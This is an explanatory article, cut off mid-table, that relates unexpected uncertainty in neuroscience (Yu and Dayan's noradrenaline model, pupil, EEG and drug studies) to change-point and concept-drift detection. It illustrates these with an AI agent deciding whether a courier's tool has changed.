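# Change-point and concept-drift detection as machine analogues of unexpected uncertainty

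## What counts as an unexpected change

Unexpected uncertainty is doubt about whether one's model of a situation still holds, caused by observations the model did not predict. The term comes from computational neuroscience, where researchers use it for a signal by which the brain may register that the world has changed and is not merely noisy. Statisticians study a closely related problem called change-point detection, and engineers who maintain deployed machine-learning models work on drift detection. In each field, a surprising observation can result from a real change or from noise, and a single observation is often not enough to tell which.

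Suppose an AI agent handles orders for a shop and looks up each parcel in a courier's database. Each lookup is a tool call, a request to outside software. Over several thousand calls, about one in fifty has timed out and a second attempt has nearly always worked, and now another call fails.

### Noise, oddball or new regime

The failure may be one of the tool's usual time-outs. The agent's estimate of the tool's failure rate already accounts for these, so the agent should try again and leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

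A surprising observation may also be an oddball, a one-off after which everything goes on as before. Suppose the courier's server lost power mid-reply and the agent received half a record followed by gibberish. This is far more surprising than a time-out, because nothing like it has happened in thousands of calls. Yet it carries almost no information about the next call, so the agent should discard the record and ask again.

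The courier may instead have retired its old interface that morning, which would make the failure the first observation from a new regime. A regime is a period in which the rules that generate observations stay the same, and a change point is the moment one regime ends and another begins. The several thousand earlier successful calls are now evidence about a service that no longer exists. Trying again won't work, so the agent has to find out how the new interface works.

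*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) gives the everyday example of a drive to work that takes longer than normal. If a lorry has broken down, the driver should keep to the same route tomorrow; if new road works have begun, the driver should consider another. The delay is the same in both cases, so its size alone does not determine the right response. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) points out that a learner should give surprising outcomes extra weight where change points are the usual source of surprise, and less weight than normal where one-off outliers are. Knowing which of the two is common and seeing the next few observations help the learner distinguish them, but a learner that must act before those observations arrive may respond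 wrongly.

A regime can contain a good deal of randomness. The courier's one failure in fifty is part of the old regime because the failure rate is stable. Some changes are also expected. O'Reilly (2013), in *Making predictions in a changing world*, contrasts the phases of the moon, which change on a timetable and leave an observer nothing new to learn, with the location of the remote control in a family living room. An unexpected change is of the second kind, a move to a state that the observer could not have predicted. If the courier had announced the date and published the new interface, an agent that had read the notice would have had to deal with the change but would have had no reason for doubt.

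How quickly an observer should conclude that the regime has changed depends on how often it assumes regimes change. O'Reilly gives the example that someone who thinks change points come about once in 10,000 trials needs more evidence to infer one than someone who expects them every ten. The assumed probability that a change point occurs at the next step is called the hazard rate. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) let it vary with the run length, the number of observations since the last change point. If the probability of a change doesn't depend on the run length, the hazard rate is constant, and changes that come every 250 steps on average give a rate of 1/250.

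Suppose the courier's interface fails every time if it has been retired and once in fifty times if it is working, and that the working interface's failures are independent of each other. With a hazard rate of one in a thousand, Bayes' rule gives a probability that the regime has changed of about 5 percent after one failure, 72 percent after two in a row and 99 percent after three. With a hazard rate of one in ten, the same single failure already raises the probability to about 85 percent. These figures also depend on the independence assumption. If the courier's time-outs tend to cluster, say during a ten-minute outage, three failures in a row are much weaker evidence of a lasting change.

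### Unexpected uncertainty and volatility

Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a familiar situation. Both this term and "unexpected uncertainty" go back to Dayan and Yu's *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (2002). In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (2005), Yu and Dayan explain the two with a weather forecast. A regular viewer knows how often the forecast is wrong and allows for it when deciding whether to take an umbrella. If El Niño sets in and the forecasts become much worse, the viewer begins to doubt the forecast itself and may turn to other sources. That doubt is unexpected uncertainty, which Yu and Dayan link to the brain chemical noradrenaline, also called norepinephrine.

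Expected uncertainty is what economists call risk, and it is also called noise, stochasticity or aleatoric uncertainty. It is easy to confuse with estimation uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bakery. A customer who has eaten one croissant by a new pastry chef knows little about what the chef's croissants are like on average. Eating more would reduce that uncertainty, but not the variation from one day's baking to the next. A change point sharply raises estimation uncertainty, because much of what the observer had learned no longer applies and the observer has seen little since the change.

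Volatility is how often or how fast the regime changes. In *Different varieties of uncertainty in human decision-making*, Bland and Schaefer (2012) give the example of a restaurant that has a diner's favourite dish on 80% of visits. If the owner replaces the chef and the figure drops to 20%, the diner faces unexpected uncertainty. If the manager keeps rewriting the menu, so that the figure is 90% one week, 20% the next and 70% the week after, the restaurant is volatile. They use "unexpected uncertainty" for rare changes and "volatility" for frequent ones, and add that people can come to expect frequent changes.

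Many authors do not distinguish unexpected uncertainty from volatility. Pulcu and Browning describe unexpected uncertainty as the result of longer-lasting changes that are "sometimes called volatility", and *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses the terms as synonyms. In *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011) use unexpected uncertainty to mean how likely the environment is to change suddenly, and they note that an earlier study had called its average level volatility. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses the term differently, for the probability, given the data, that the regime has just changed, which is now usually called change-point probability. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*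 treats the hazard rate as equivalent to volatility.

Volatility, unexpected uncertainty and the hazard rate are related but distinct. Volatility describes the environment over a stretch of time, while unexpected uncertainty is an observer's doubt at a particular moment. Change-point probability is one way to quantify that doubt. If a courier alters its interface every Monday, the environment is volatile, but an agent that knows the pattern has little reason for doubt on a Thursday. The agent may be in much more doubt after a strange error this morning from a courier that has changed nothing in five years, even though that environment is stable. The hazard rate is the observer's assumption, before seeing the latest observation, about how often changes occur, and it can be badly wrong.

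### How far to move an estimate

Much of the literature on learning in changing environments starts from one short formula, the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the observed value minus the predicted one, and the learning rate is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. Suppose the agent expects the courier to answer in 2 seconds and the answer takes 12. The prediction error is 10 seconds, so the new estimate is 3 seconds with a learning rate of 0.1 and 11 seconds with a learning rate of 0.9. Bruckner and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the new estimate as a weighted average, in which the weight of the latest observation is the learning rate and the weight of the old estimate is one minus the learning rate.

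If the slow answer was noise, 3 seconds is the better forecast for the next call, though if it was an oddball, even 3 seconds has shifted too far toward it. If the courier has switched to a slower server, 11 seconds is much closer. O'Reilly frames the same choice as how far back to look. In an environment that never changes, the average of all past observations is the best estimate of the mean. After an abrupt change, it may be best to use only the observations since then. A fixed learning rate is a compromise that either overreacts in quiet periods or adapts too slowly after a change.

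### Changes in the inputs and changes in the answers

Machine learning adds a distinction that the courier example has so far hidden. Write x for a model's input and y for the correct output. P(x) is then the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x) gives the probability of each output for a given input. *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) sets out the two ways in which the data a model meets in use can differ from its training data. In covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and output does not:

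P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), with P(y|x) unchanged

In concept drift that relation itself changes:

P_train(y|x) ≠ P_test(y|x)

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) illustrates covariate shift with a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic factors and has a gradually changing customer base. A lender, for example, might get more young applicants. If a young applicant with a given income and debts is as likely to repay as before, only P(x) has changed. But if interest rates rise and applicants with the same ages, incomes and debts now default more often, P(y|x) has changed, which is concept drift.

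These labels are no more settled than the neuroscientific ones. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, count any change in the joint distribution of x and y as concept drift, including covariate shift, which some authors call "virtual" drift. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, notes the lack of consensus and limits the term to changes in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. The narrower usage is more helpful for deciding what to do, because it reserves "concept drift" for cases where some of what the model learned has become false. Under covariate shift, the correct answer to each input stays the same, although the model may do badly on kinds of input that were rare in its training. Lu and colleagues observe that the two often occur together in practice.

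### Detecting, learning faster and acting cautiously

Any system that handles change by detecting it has to monitor some quantity, judge whether that quantity has changed, and then respond. It can only detect changes that affect the quantity it monitors. An agent that counts failed calls to a courier's interface will detect within a few attempts that the interface has been retired. But if the courier changes status code 7 from "delivered" to "returned", every call still succeeds, so the failure count doesn't rise and the agent tells customers that their returned parcels have arrived. This is concept drift, and a monitor that watched only the inputs would also miss it if the mix of inputs stayed the same.

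Lu and colleagues similarly divide the field into detecting drift, understanding when, how and where it occurs, and adapting to it. They use "adaptation" to mean updating the model so that it loses as little accuracy as possible and recovers it quickly, which amounts to learning faster. This does not cover how the system acts while its model is still wrong. Acting cautiously during that time, by pausing, checking, asking or choosing reversible steps, is a separate response.

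An agent can have the first response without the second. For example, an agent might free disk space with a clean-up tool that used to empty whatever folder the agent named, but after an update deletes the folder as well. With a high learning rate, the agent might need only three calls to form an accurate picture of the new behaviour, but by then three folders would be gone. The second response can also occur without the first. If the agent followed a fixed rule to stop and ask its operator after any unfamiliar message, it would lose at most one folder if the tool reported the deletion, but its estimate of what the tool does would stay the same. Detection can also happen with neither response, as when an alarm goes into a log that nobody reads.

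People may have the same two responses, and the two may conflict. In *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012) propose that uncertainty creates a dilemma between a motive to learn quickly about the unknown, which they connect with curiosity, and a motive to avoid it because it may be dangerous, which they connect with cautiousness. In their account of choices in a changing environment, unexpected uncertainty drives curiosity and estimation uncertainty drives caution. If they are right, sensing that the world has changed does not in itself make people careful, and may well lead them to try things. But a change point also raises estimation uncertainty, so an option that has just changed can be both more interesting and more worth avoiding.

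The two responses also require different amounts of evidence. After one failed call to the courier, on the assumptions above, the probability of a new regime was about 5 percent. That is too low to justify discarding what the agent has learned from several thousand calls. Whether it justifies stopping depends on what the agent is about to do. The agent can reasonably go ahead with sending one customer a routine message. But if it is about to cancel four hundred orders because their parcels seem to be missing, a 5 percent chance that the lookup no longer works is a good reason to ask someone first. The probability of a change doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do or whether anyone could undo it, so the agent needs another source for that information.

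## The model that assigns unexpected uncertainty to noradrenaline

Small groups of neurons deep in the brain release the chemicals noradrenaline and acetylcholine across the whole cortex. The noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, in the brainstem, and most of the acetylcholine comes from the basal forebrain. Because both chemicals reach so widely, earlier theories tended to give them similar general roles, such as adjusting the signal-to-noise ratio. Yu and Dayan proposed a model with more specific roles, in which acetylcholine represents expected uncertainty, noradrenaline represents unexpected uncertainty, and a learner needs both to decide when the regime has changed.

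### From one uncertainty to two

Dayan and Yu's proposal began as a revision of their earlier theory, in which acetylcholine represented an animal's uncertainty about which context it was in. When they extended that theory to learning in 2002, it implied that an animal unsure of its context should learn less about the presumed context from each observation, since the observation may belong to a different one. But experiments had shown that animals learn faster about stimuli whose consequences vary, and that this faster learning depends on acetylcholine. Dayan and Yu concluded that they had merged uncertainty about the details of a context with doubt about whether that context still holds.

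The 2002 model separates expected from unexpected uncertainty. A learner tracks a hidden quantity that drifts a little at every step and occasionally jumps. Acetylcholine represents the variance of the learner's current estimate. Noradrenaline represents the latest prediction error divided by the size of error the learner expects. While this ratio is below a threshold, the learner updates its estimate with a Kalman filter, a standard method that sets the learning rate according to how uncertain the estimate is. When the ratio exceeds the threshold, the learner assumes a jump and adds a large amount to the variance, which raises the learning rate.

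In simulations, a learner without noradrenaline did well until the first jump, but its average error over a long run was more than ten times that of the intact learner. The intact learner still missed one of the large shifts in a sample run, and its error grew if the threshold was set too low or too high.

This model had only one context, whose value could jump. Dayan and Yu did not resolve how a learner should distinguish a change within the current context from a switch to a different one. Their 2005 model deals with switches between contexts.

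### The task with coloured arrows

Yu and Dayan's task combines two standard experiments. In the Posner task, a cue indicates where a target will appear and is right on a fixed proportion of trials. In attention-shifting tasks, the cue is fully reliable, but the experimenter changes which cue matters without warning. On each trial of the combined task, a participant sees several coloured arrows, each pointing left or right, and then has to respond as quickly as possible to a light that comes on at one side. The arrow of one colour predicts the light's side with a certain probability, called its validity, while the other arrows point at random. After many trials, the experimenter changes the predictive colour and its validity without telling the participant.

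The simulated learner knows this general structure but not the current colour or validity. With h colours, its assumptions are:

- The light appears where the predictive arrow points with probability γ, the validity, and on the other side with probability 1 − γ.
- The same colour remains predictive on the next trial with probability τ. Otherwise one of the other h − 1 colours takes over, each with equal probability.
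- The validity stays constant until the colour changes, and then takes a new random value within a fixed range.
- Each arrow is equally likely to point left or right.

The hazard rate is therefore 1 − τ. In two of their simulations, Yu and Dayan set τ to 0.995 and 0.998, so a switch came on average every 200 or 500 trials.

Suppose there are five colours, blue has been predictive, and the light now appears on the side opposite to the blue arrow. Blue may have been wrong only on this trial, or another colour may have become predictive. If another colour has taken over, one trial is little help in identifying it, because about two of the other four arrows will have pointed to the light by chance.

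An exact learner would have to consider that the last switch may have come on any past trial and to any colour. For each colour it would also have to keep a probability for every possible validity, and recompute all of them after each trial. Yu and Dayan regard this as too costly for a brain. (Adams and MacKay's method, which a later section explains, organises a similar calculation by run length.)

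### Keeping a single hypothesis

Since regimes usually last for many trials, a learner can do well with one working hypothesis that it revises or drops. The approximate learner stores four things: the colour it assumes to be predictive, that colour's estimated validity, its confidence that this is the right colour, and the number of trials since it adopted the colour. It spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other colours. The model's two chemical signals are then:

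ACh = 1 − estimated validity of the assumed cue

NE = 1 − confidence that it is still the right cue

ACh is the acetylcholine level and NE is the noradrenaline (norepinephrine) level. Yu and Dayan suggest that the prefrontal cortex holds the other two items, the assumed colour and the trial count, in working memory.

The estimated validity is the share of trials in the current regime on which the cue was right. Updating that share is equivalent to a delta rule whose learning rate is one divided by the number of trials so far in the regime, so the hundredth trial moves the estimate by a hundredth of the prediction error. When the learner infers a switch and adopts a new colour, it restarts the count, and the next few trials move the estimate a lot. In this model, noradrenaline speeds up learning about validity by triggering that restart.

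Both signals also reduce the learner's reliance on the assumed cue to predict the next target. People in the Posner task respond faster when the cue is right than when it is wrong, and in the model the size of this difference is proportional to (1 − ACh) × (1 − NE). With an estimated invalidity of 0.15 and almost no doubt about the colour, the product is about 0.85. If doubt rises to 0.9, the product falls to 0.085, and the participant relies almost entirely on seeing the light. This resembles caution only in that the participant gives expectation less weight relative to the senses, since the model has no term for the consequences of a mistake.

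### When to give up on a cue

If the light appears where the assumed cue pointed, confidence rises. If it appears on the other side, the learner compares two explanations:

the cue is still the right one but failed this time: ACh × (1 − NE)

a different cue is now the right one: 0.5 × NE

The 0.5 is there because about half of all the arrows will agree with the light on any trial, whichever colour is predictive. The learner infers a switch when the second quantity is larger, which rearranges to:

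NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

Here NE is the learner's doubt just before the mismatch. The rule uses the same calculation as the example of the courier's failed calls. A mismatch multiplies the odds of a change by 0.5/ACh, and the learner switches once a change is more likely than not. The table applies the rule to three levels of invalidity. Its last column starts from a doubt of 1 percent, holds ACh fixed and ignores the small chance of a new change on each trial.

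| Estimated invalidity (ACh) | Threshold for NE | One mismatch multiplies the odds of a switch by | Mismatches in a row before the learner infers a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.23 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 9 |

So the more unreliable the learner believes its cue to be, the more evidence it needs before abandoning the cue. *How uncertain are you?* measured people's pupils as they learned and likewise found that high expected uncertainty makes real changes harder to detect. Both chemicals reduce the learner's reliance on the cue when it predicts the next target, but they oppose each other when it decides whether the regime has changed.

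Yu and Dayan also assume that the learner infers a change, even without a rise in noradrenaline, if ACh rises above the highest invalidity the learner considers possible. They say this assumption needs testing.

After inferring a switch, the simulated learner goes ten trials without assuming any cue. It then adopts a colour as its assumed cue, with a confidence of 0.7 and the lowest validity in its range. The ten-trial delay is assumed rather than derived, and represents the time an animal might need to form a new hypothesis.

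### What the simulations showed

The main demonstration uses five colours and three regimes of 200 trials each, with invalidities of 1, 30 and 15 percent. The learner tracked the predictive colour well. ACh settled near the true invalidity in each regime, while NE stayed low for most of the trials and surged at the switches. A chance run of mismatches occasionally set off a false alarm.

Yu and Dayan also compared the approximation with the exact learner and with a simple learner that used only the current trial. The approximation came close to the exact learner across the range of validities, and it beat the simple learner whenever the predictive arrow was better than chance. When no arrow helped, the simple learner did slightly better, because the approximation tended to stay with a colour that had worked in an earlier block.

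They then repeated the 600 trials with weakened signals. With noradrenaline at half its normal level, the learner detected the first switch late and never responded to the second. It kept relying on the old colour, a pattern known as perseveration, and in the third regime acetylcholine rose gradually as the mismatches accumulated. The learner treated a real change as noise, and the higher acetylcholine raised the threshold for detecting that change. With acetylcholine at half its normal level, the learner overestimated the cue's validity, gave too much weight to each mismatch and raised many false alarms.

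Weakening both signals did less harm than weakening either one alone. The threshold rule explains this if halving a signal halves the number that enters the rule. At a true invalidity of 0.30, an intact learner switches when its underlying doubt passes about 0.38. Halving only noradrenaline raises this threshold to 0.75, halving only acetylcholine lowers it to 0.23, and halving both puts it at 0.46, fairly close to normal. Performance did not fully recover, since the acetylcholine signal no longer tracked the true invalidity and false alarms remained more common than in the intact learner. In a larger set of simulations, Yu and Dayan cut acetylcholine to 1 percent of normal and varied noradrenaline. At intermediate levels of noradrenaline, performance came close to that of the intact model.

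More noradrenaline can help or hurt performance, depending on whether the learner's assumed hazard rate suits its environment. Yu and Dayan simulated a maze experiment in which rats had to switch from spatial to visual cues and did so faster when given a drug that boosts noradrenaline. The simulated rats expected a change about once in 10,000 trials but met one after only 25. Raising their noradrenaline by 10 percent made them adopt the new cue considerably faster, because it offset an assumed hazard rate that was far too low for this experiment. Yu and Dayan warn that the same boost can impair performance elsewhere by making an animal readier to infer changes that have not happened.

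### Fast bursts as an interrupt signal

The 2005 model concerns noradrenaline levels over minutes or longer, but neurons in the locus coeruleus also fire in short bursts. In one well-studied task, a monkey must release a bar when it sees a rare target and keep pressing when it sees a common distractor. Even after long practice, these neurons fire bursts in response to targets but not distractors. The rules have not changed, so the bursts can't be signalling a new regime.

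Dayan and Yu, in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, propose that they signal an unexpected change of state within a familiar task. In their model a trial ends in a target with probability 0.2 and in a distractor with probability 0.8, which makes the distractor the default. The learner receives a stream of noisy evidence about which of the two has appeared, and the burst is:

NE = P(target, given the evidence so far) / P(target)

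The ratio is 1 before any evidence arrives. The simulated monkey responds once the probability of a target passes 0.95, when the ratio is 4.75. If targets made up half of all trials, the ratio would then be only 1.9. Recordings do show weaker bursts when targets are more common, though it is not clear that they shrink in exact proportion. The model also reproduces the finding that the bursts line up more closely with the monkey's response than with the target's appearance. Dayan and Yu note that this match looks better than it should because the model leaves out the natural variation in response times.

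The model fits less well with the findings that the neurons do not burst at distractors when distractors are the rare stimulus, and that they stop bursting at targets that require no action. If the default were simply the more frequent state, a rare distractor should produce a burst. The signal seems to depend on both how improbable the event is and whether it calls for a different action.

Dayan and Yu compare the burst to an interrupt in a computer, a signal that halts normal processing so that the machine can deal with an event such as a keystroke. Because the brain's processing is spread out rather than centralised like a computer's, an equivalent signal would have to go almost everywhere, as noradrenaline does. *Network reset* gives a related account based on crustaceans, in which chemicals like noradrenaline abruptly stop activity in a network of neurons and reorganise the network.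 *Neuromodulated Goal-Driven Perception in Uncertain Domains* (2019) builds a similar mechanism into an artificial neural network. A noradrenaline burst resets the units that track expected uncertainty so that the network can quickly learn a new goal.

An interrupt stops the current activity without determining what should replace it. In the monkey's task, a fast, practised movement follows the interrupt, but in another setting it might be a pause or a search for information.

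Both accounts treat noradrenaline as one signal broadcast to the whole brain. Yu and Dayan based this on recordings in which locus coeruleus neurons behaved much alike. However, *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* reports that in mice, individual neurons send their fibres mainly to particular subsets of brain regions, and neurons in different parts of the locus coeruleus are active at different times.

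### How the two uncertainties run together

Yu and Dayan concede that the line between expected and unexpected uncertainty is "rather blurred", because a learner can often acquire a richer model that turns unexpected uncertainty into expected uncertainty. For example, someone who has lived through several El Niños knows that forecasts become unreliable in some years and may know how often. They reply that some kinds of variation are still more unexpected than others at any moment, and that noradrenaline should track the more unexpected kinds.

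Their own model blurs the distinction between expected and unexpected uncertainty. The simulated learner already assumes that the predictive colour will change at some point and has a probability for the change, but doesn't know when it will happen or what the new colour will be. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* describes a widely used model of learning in changing environments that goes further. Its learner always believes to some degree that the environment may be changing, and this belief affects the precision of every prediction. The paper therefore prefers the name "environmental" uncertainty. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* similarly represents both uncertainties as settings of a single model, one for how reliably a situation produces its cues and one for how predictably situations follow each other.

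The model's acetylcholine signal has a similar problem. Yu and Dayan acknowledge that it combines the noise in a task with estimation uncertainty, the learner's ignorance of a new situation.

Expected and unexpected uncertainty remain distinct even when the world changes in a way that the learner's model does not include. Suppose the light in the arrow task began to alternate between left and right regardless of any arrow. The learner, having no hypothesis of this kind, would presumably give up one colour after another without finding one that worked. But it would keep registering that its current colour was failing, because the threshold rule compares that colour with a generic 50 percent chance and does not require a hypothesis that explains the change.

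## Evidence from neurons, pupils and drugs

Yu and Dayan's theory makes two testable predictions. The first is that noradrenaline should rise when an observation suggests a new regime, but not merely because a situation is noisy. The second is that changing the amount of noradrenaline should change how readily an animal or person gives up an old estimate. Researchers have tested the first mainly by measuring people's pupils and brain waves, and the second with drugs and by stimulating neurons in animals.

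### Why pupil size is an indirect measure

The human locus coeruleus has fewer than 100,000 noradrenaline neurons and is hard to pick out on a brain scan, so most studies of people measure pupil size instead. Under constant light, pupils widen as arousal rises, and *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback* summarises the evidence that the locus coeruleus contributes to this. Artificially activating the locus coeruleus in mice widens their pupils, and in people its activity on brain scans correlates with pupil size.

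In monkeys, though, the pupil is widest some 600 to 800 milliseconds after the neurons fire (Li, Marble and colleagues, 2026, *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*). Other chemicals, including acetylcholine and serotonin, probably affect the pupil too. This makes it harder to test Yu and Dayan's theory with pupil measurements, because acetylcholine is the theory's signal for expected uncertainty, and a wider pupil could in principle reflect acetylcholine or noradrenaline. Timing helps a little to tell them apart, since acetylcholine mostly goes with slower changes in pupil size than the brief dilations that follow a surprise. Mental effort also widens the pupils, and surprising events may simply take more effort to deal with.

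The other common measure is the P300, a positive peak in the scalp's electrical activity (EEG) about a third of a second or more after a surprising event. It has an early part over the front of the head, the P3a, and a later part further back, the P3b. Drugs that act on acetylcholine also alter the P300, so it is no more specific to noradrenaline than the pupil is.

### Pupils and the probability of a change

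*A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) describes an experiment that separated noise from change. Thirty people repeatedly predicted the next number in a series. The numbers scattered around a mean, with a standard deviation of 5 or 10 that was fixed within each block of 200 trials. The mean jumped without warning. It never jumped within three trials of the last jump, and after that it had a 0.1 probability of jumping on each trial. Each new number stayed on the screen for two seconds at constant brightness while a camera recorded the person's pupil.

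Nassar and colleagues compared pupil size with two quantities from a Bayesian model of the task, change-point probability and relative uncertainty. Relative uncertainty is the share of the total uncertainty about the next number that comes from not knowing the current mean. The pupil widened more during the two seconds when change-point probability was higher. Its average size followed relative uncertainty, peaking on the trial after a jump and shrinking as the person saw more numbers from the new regime.

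The noise level had no effect of its own on either measure. It mattered only because an error of a given size is better evidence of a jump when the numbers usually scatter less, and pupils widened more in that case. This is close to what the theory predicts. But pupils also widened strongly when a prediction was exactly right, which isn't evidence of a change, though it may be a pleasant surprise.

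In the number task, a high probability of a jump also means high uncertainty about the new mean. *How uncertain are you?* separated these two quantities with a guessing game. A stick figure hid a stone more often in one hand than in the other and occasionally swapped its preferred hand. With only two hands, a player who is nearly certain of a swap also knows which hand to choose, so uncertainty is greatest when the probability of a swap is 50 percent. Twenty-six people played with a figure that used its preferred hand 75 percent of the time, and another 37 played at both 85 and 65 percent. In all three conditions, pupils widened more when the probability of a swap was higher and when uncertainty was greater, and each effect remained after controlling for the other. At 65 percent, the effects appeared only from about two seconds after the feedback.

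The results for the swaps were weaker. Pupils widened more after a swap than before it only in the 75 percent condition, where a swap came once a player had chosen the better hand eight times in a row. In the other two conditions, swaps came at random, sometimes while the player was still unsure which hand was better. Each player experienced only about six swaps there, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Unexpected uncertainty is an observer's doubt, so the theory predicts that pupils will follow a player's belief more closely than the actual swap. But researchers can't observe that belief, so the positive findings depend on how well their model estimates it.

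Filipowicz, Glaze and colleagues (2020), in *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, found that pupil responses to a tone depended on what people had come to expect, not only on whether the tone had changed sides. In their experiment, 78 people predicted whether the next tone would come from the left or the right. The source switched sides with a hazard rate of 0.01, 0.30 or 0.99, depending on the block, and one tone in five came from the wrong side. When switches were rare, pupils widened more after a tone that changed sides than after a repeat. At a hazard rate of 0.99 they did not, and wrong predictions produced a larger response when the tone had stayed on the same side.

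This response occurs even when people have no task. In *Tonal Surprisal and Contextual Shifts Evoke Distinct Pupil Dilation* (2026), participants only listened to sequences of tones. Their pupils widened when one predictable pattern gave way to another, but not when a predictable sequence became random or a random one became predictable. Those last two transitions are also change points, so the pupil does not respond to every kind.

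### The same response before more learning and before less

Unlike these experiments, a study by Li and colleagues compared change points with oddballs. It tested 63 people, of whom 60 gave usable pupil data and 57 usable EEG data. On each trial, participants saw two coloured patches for a fifth of a second, reproduced both colours from memory, and then predicted the next two. In one block of 120 trials, the average colour of each patch jumped with a probability of 0.15 and then stayed near its new value. In another block, the average only drifted, but a patch took a random colour for one trial with the same probability. The researchers told participants which kind of block they were in.

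Pupils widened more after surprising colours in both blocks, between 1.5 and 4 seconds after the patches appeared, and the P3a also grew. On trials with a stronger response, people moved their predictions more in the change-point block and less in the oddball block, as an ideal observer would. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank had found the same reversal for the P300 in 2019, and this experiment extends it to the pupil.

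People's reproductions of a colour were usually biased towards the colour they had predicted. In both blocks, this bias was weaker on trials with a stronger arousal response. High noradrenaline has a similar effect in Yu and Dayan's model.

Li and colleagues interpret the response as a switch of mental context. A change point requires one switch, into the new regime, while an oddball requires two, out of the usual context and back before the next prediction. They therefore expected an extra dilation after oddballs and found one, but it came 200 to 1,500 milliseconds after the next prediction instead of before it. They attribute this to the pupil's delay, which would mean that the underlying activity in the locus coeruleus came early enough. They also accept that effort could explain the extra dilation, because people have to recall an older colour after an oddball.

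Two details limit the conclusions the experiment can support. Participants had read what kind of block they were in, so they did not have to work out whether surprises would last. Even so, many learned in much the same way in both blocks, and the link between arousal and learning came mainly from those who adjusted their learning to the block. The arousal response seems to accompany noticing that an observation does not belong with the previous ones, while a person's knowledge of the situation determines whether they learn from it.

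The evidence on detection is therefore fairly good. Across several tasks, people's arousal rises with the estimated probability that the regime has changed, and noise alone does not raise it in the same way. But arousal also rises after oddballs, so it can't by itself distinguish a lasting change from a passing one. None of these studies measured noradrenaline, so they show a signal roughly like the one Yu and Dayan described but don't establish which chemical carries it.

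### Drugs and other causal tests

To show that noradrenaline causes faster learning, researchers have to change its level. The maze experiment that Yu and Dayan simulated used idazoxan, a drug that increases noradrenaline release by blocking a receptor through which noradrenaline neurons restrain their own activity. The rats' faster switching agrees with the theory, but general alertness or closer attention to the visual cues could also have helped them. The simulation does not rule this out, because its result depended on the hazard rate that Yu and Dayan assumed for the rats.

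*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* tested learning rate directly in people. Thirty-two volunteers played a version of the number task in which they placed a shield on a line to block missiles. Each played twice, a week apart, once after a placebo and once after 40 milligrams of atomoxetine, a drug that slows the removal of noradrenaline after its release. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. The analysis of learning left out two people who performed poorly.

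On average, atomoxetine did not change learning rates, the P300 or the hazard rate that best explained people's predictions. That hazard rate was 0.31 with the placebo and 0.33 with the drug, although the true share of change points was only 0.08. But after change points, atomoxetine sped up learning in people who had learned slowly with the placebo and slowed it in people who had learned quickly.

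Some of this would happen without any drug, because someone with an unusually low score in one session tends to score nearer the average in another. To estimate how much, the researchers shuffled the session labels 100,000 times. The shuffled data gave a relation at least as strong as the real one in 4 percent of shuffles for the less obvious change points, 7 percent for the obvious ones, and 42 percent for trials without a change point. Learning rates after change points also differed less from person to person with the drug than with the placebo. Together, these results are suggestive but not strong evidence of a causal effect.

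This result also fits poorly with Yu and Dayan's model, in which more noradrenaline always makes a learner readier to infer a change, so atomoxetine should not have slowed anyone's learning. A common explanation is that learning is fastest at a medium level of arousal and slower on either side, a relationship known as an inverted U. This would explain the pattern, but because nobody measured the volunteers' noradrenaline, it could explain many other patterns too. Atomoxetine also raises dopamine in the cortex, and dopamine may affect learning rates too.

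Nassar tried a different intervention in a second experiment with 29 people, seven of whom he excluded for blinking or looking away too often. The sound that announced each number occasionally changed without warning. Participants knew that the sounds had nothing to do with the numbers, yet their pupils widened. Their learning rates then rose if their pupils had been small beforehand and fell slightly if their pupils had been large, though the fall could be due to chance. The new sounds were also louder on average, so the experiment manipulated arousal in general rather than noradrenaline in particular. Still, surprising sounds changed how much people learned about the unrelated numbers, a disadvantage one would expect of a signal that reaches the whole brain.

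Animal experiments have manipulated locus coeruleus signals more directly. According to *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, signals from the locus coeruleus to the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in tracking change, make rats rely less on a learned model of their task and choose more randomly. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* cites experiments in which artificially exciting the locus coeruleus altered learning from sensory input. These results support a causal role for the locus coeruleus in flexible behaviour, but they don't show that its neurons compute the probability of a change.

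### Neurons that respond to different events

The theory treats noradrenaline as a single number that the whole brain receives. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* tested whether the neurons behave that way while animals learn, using recordings from 241 noradrenaline neurons in 19 mice. A mouse heard or saw a signal to begin, licked a left or right spout, and sometimes got water. The probability of water at each spout changed every so often, so the mouse had to keep learning.

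In one respect the neurons did act together, since all but one of them fired faster just after the starting signal. They differed in what else affected them:

| Event | Neurons towards the top of the locus coeruleus | Neurons towards the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse changes its choice | More active than when it repeats a choice | Less active than when it repeats a choice |
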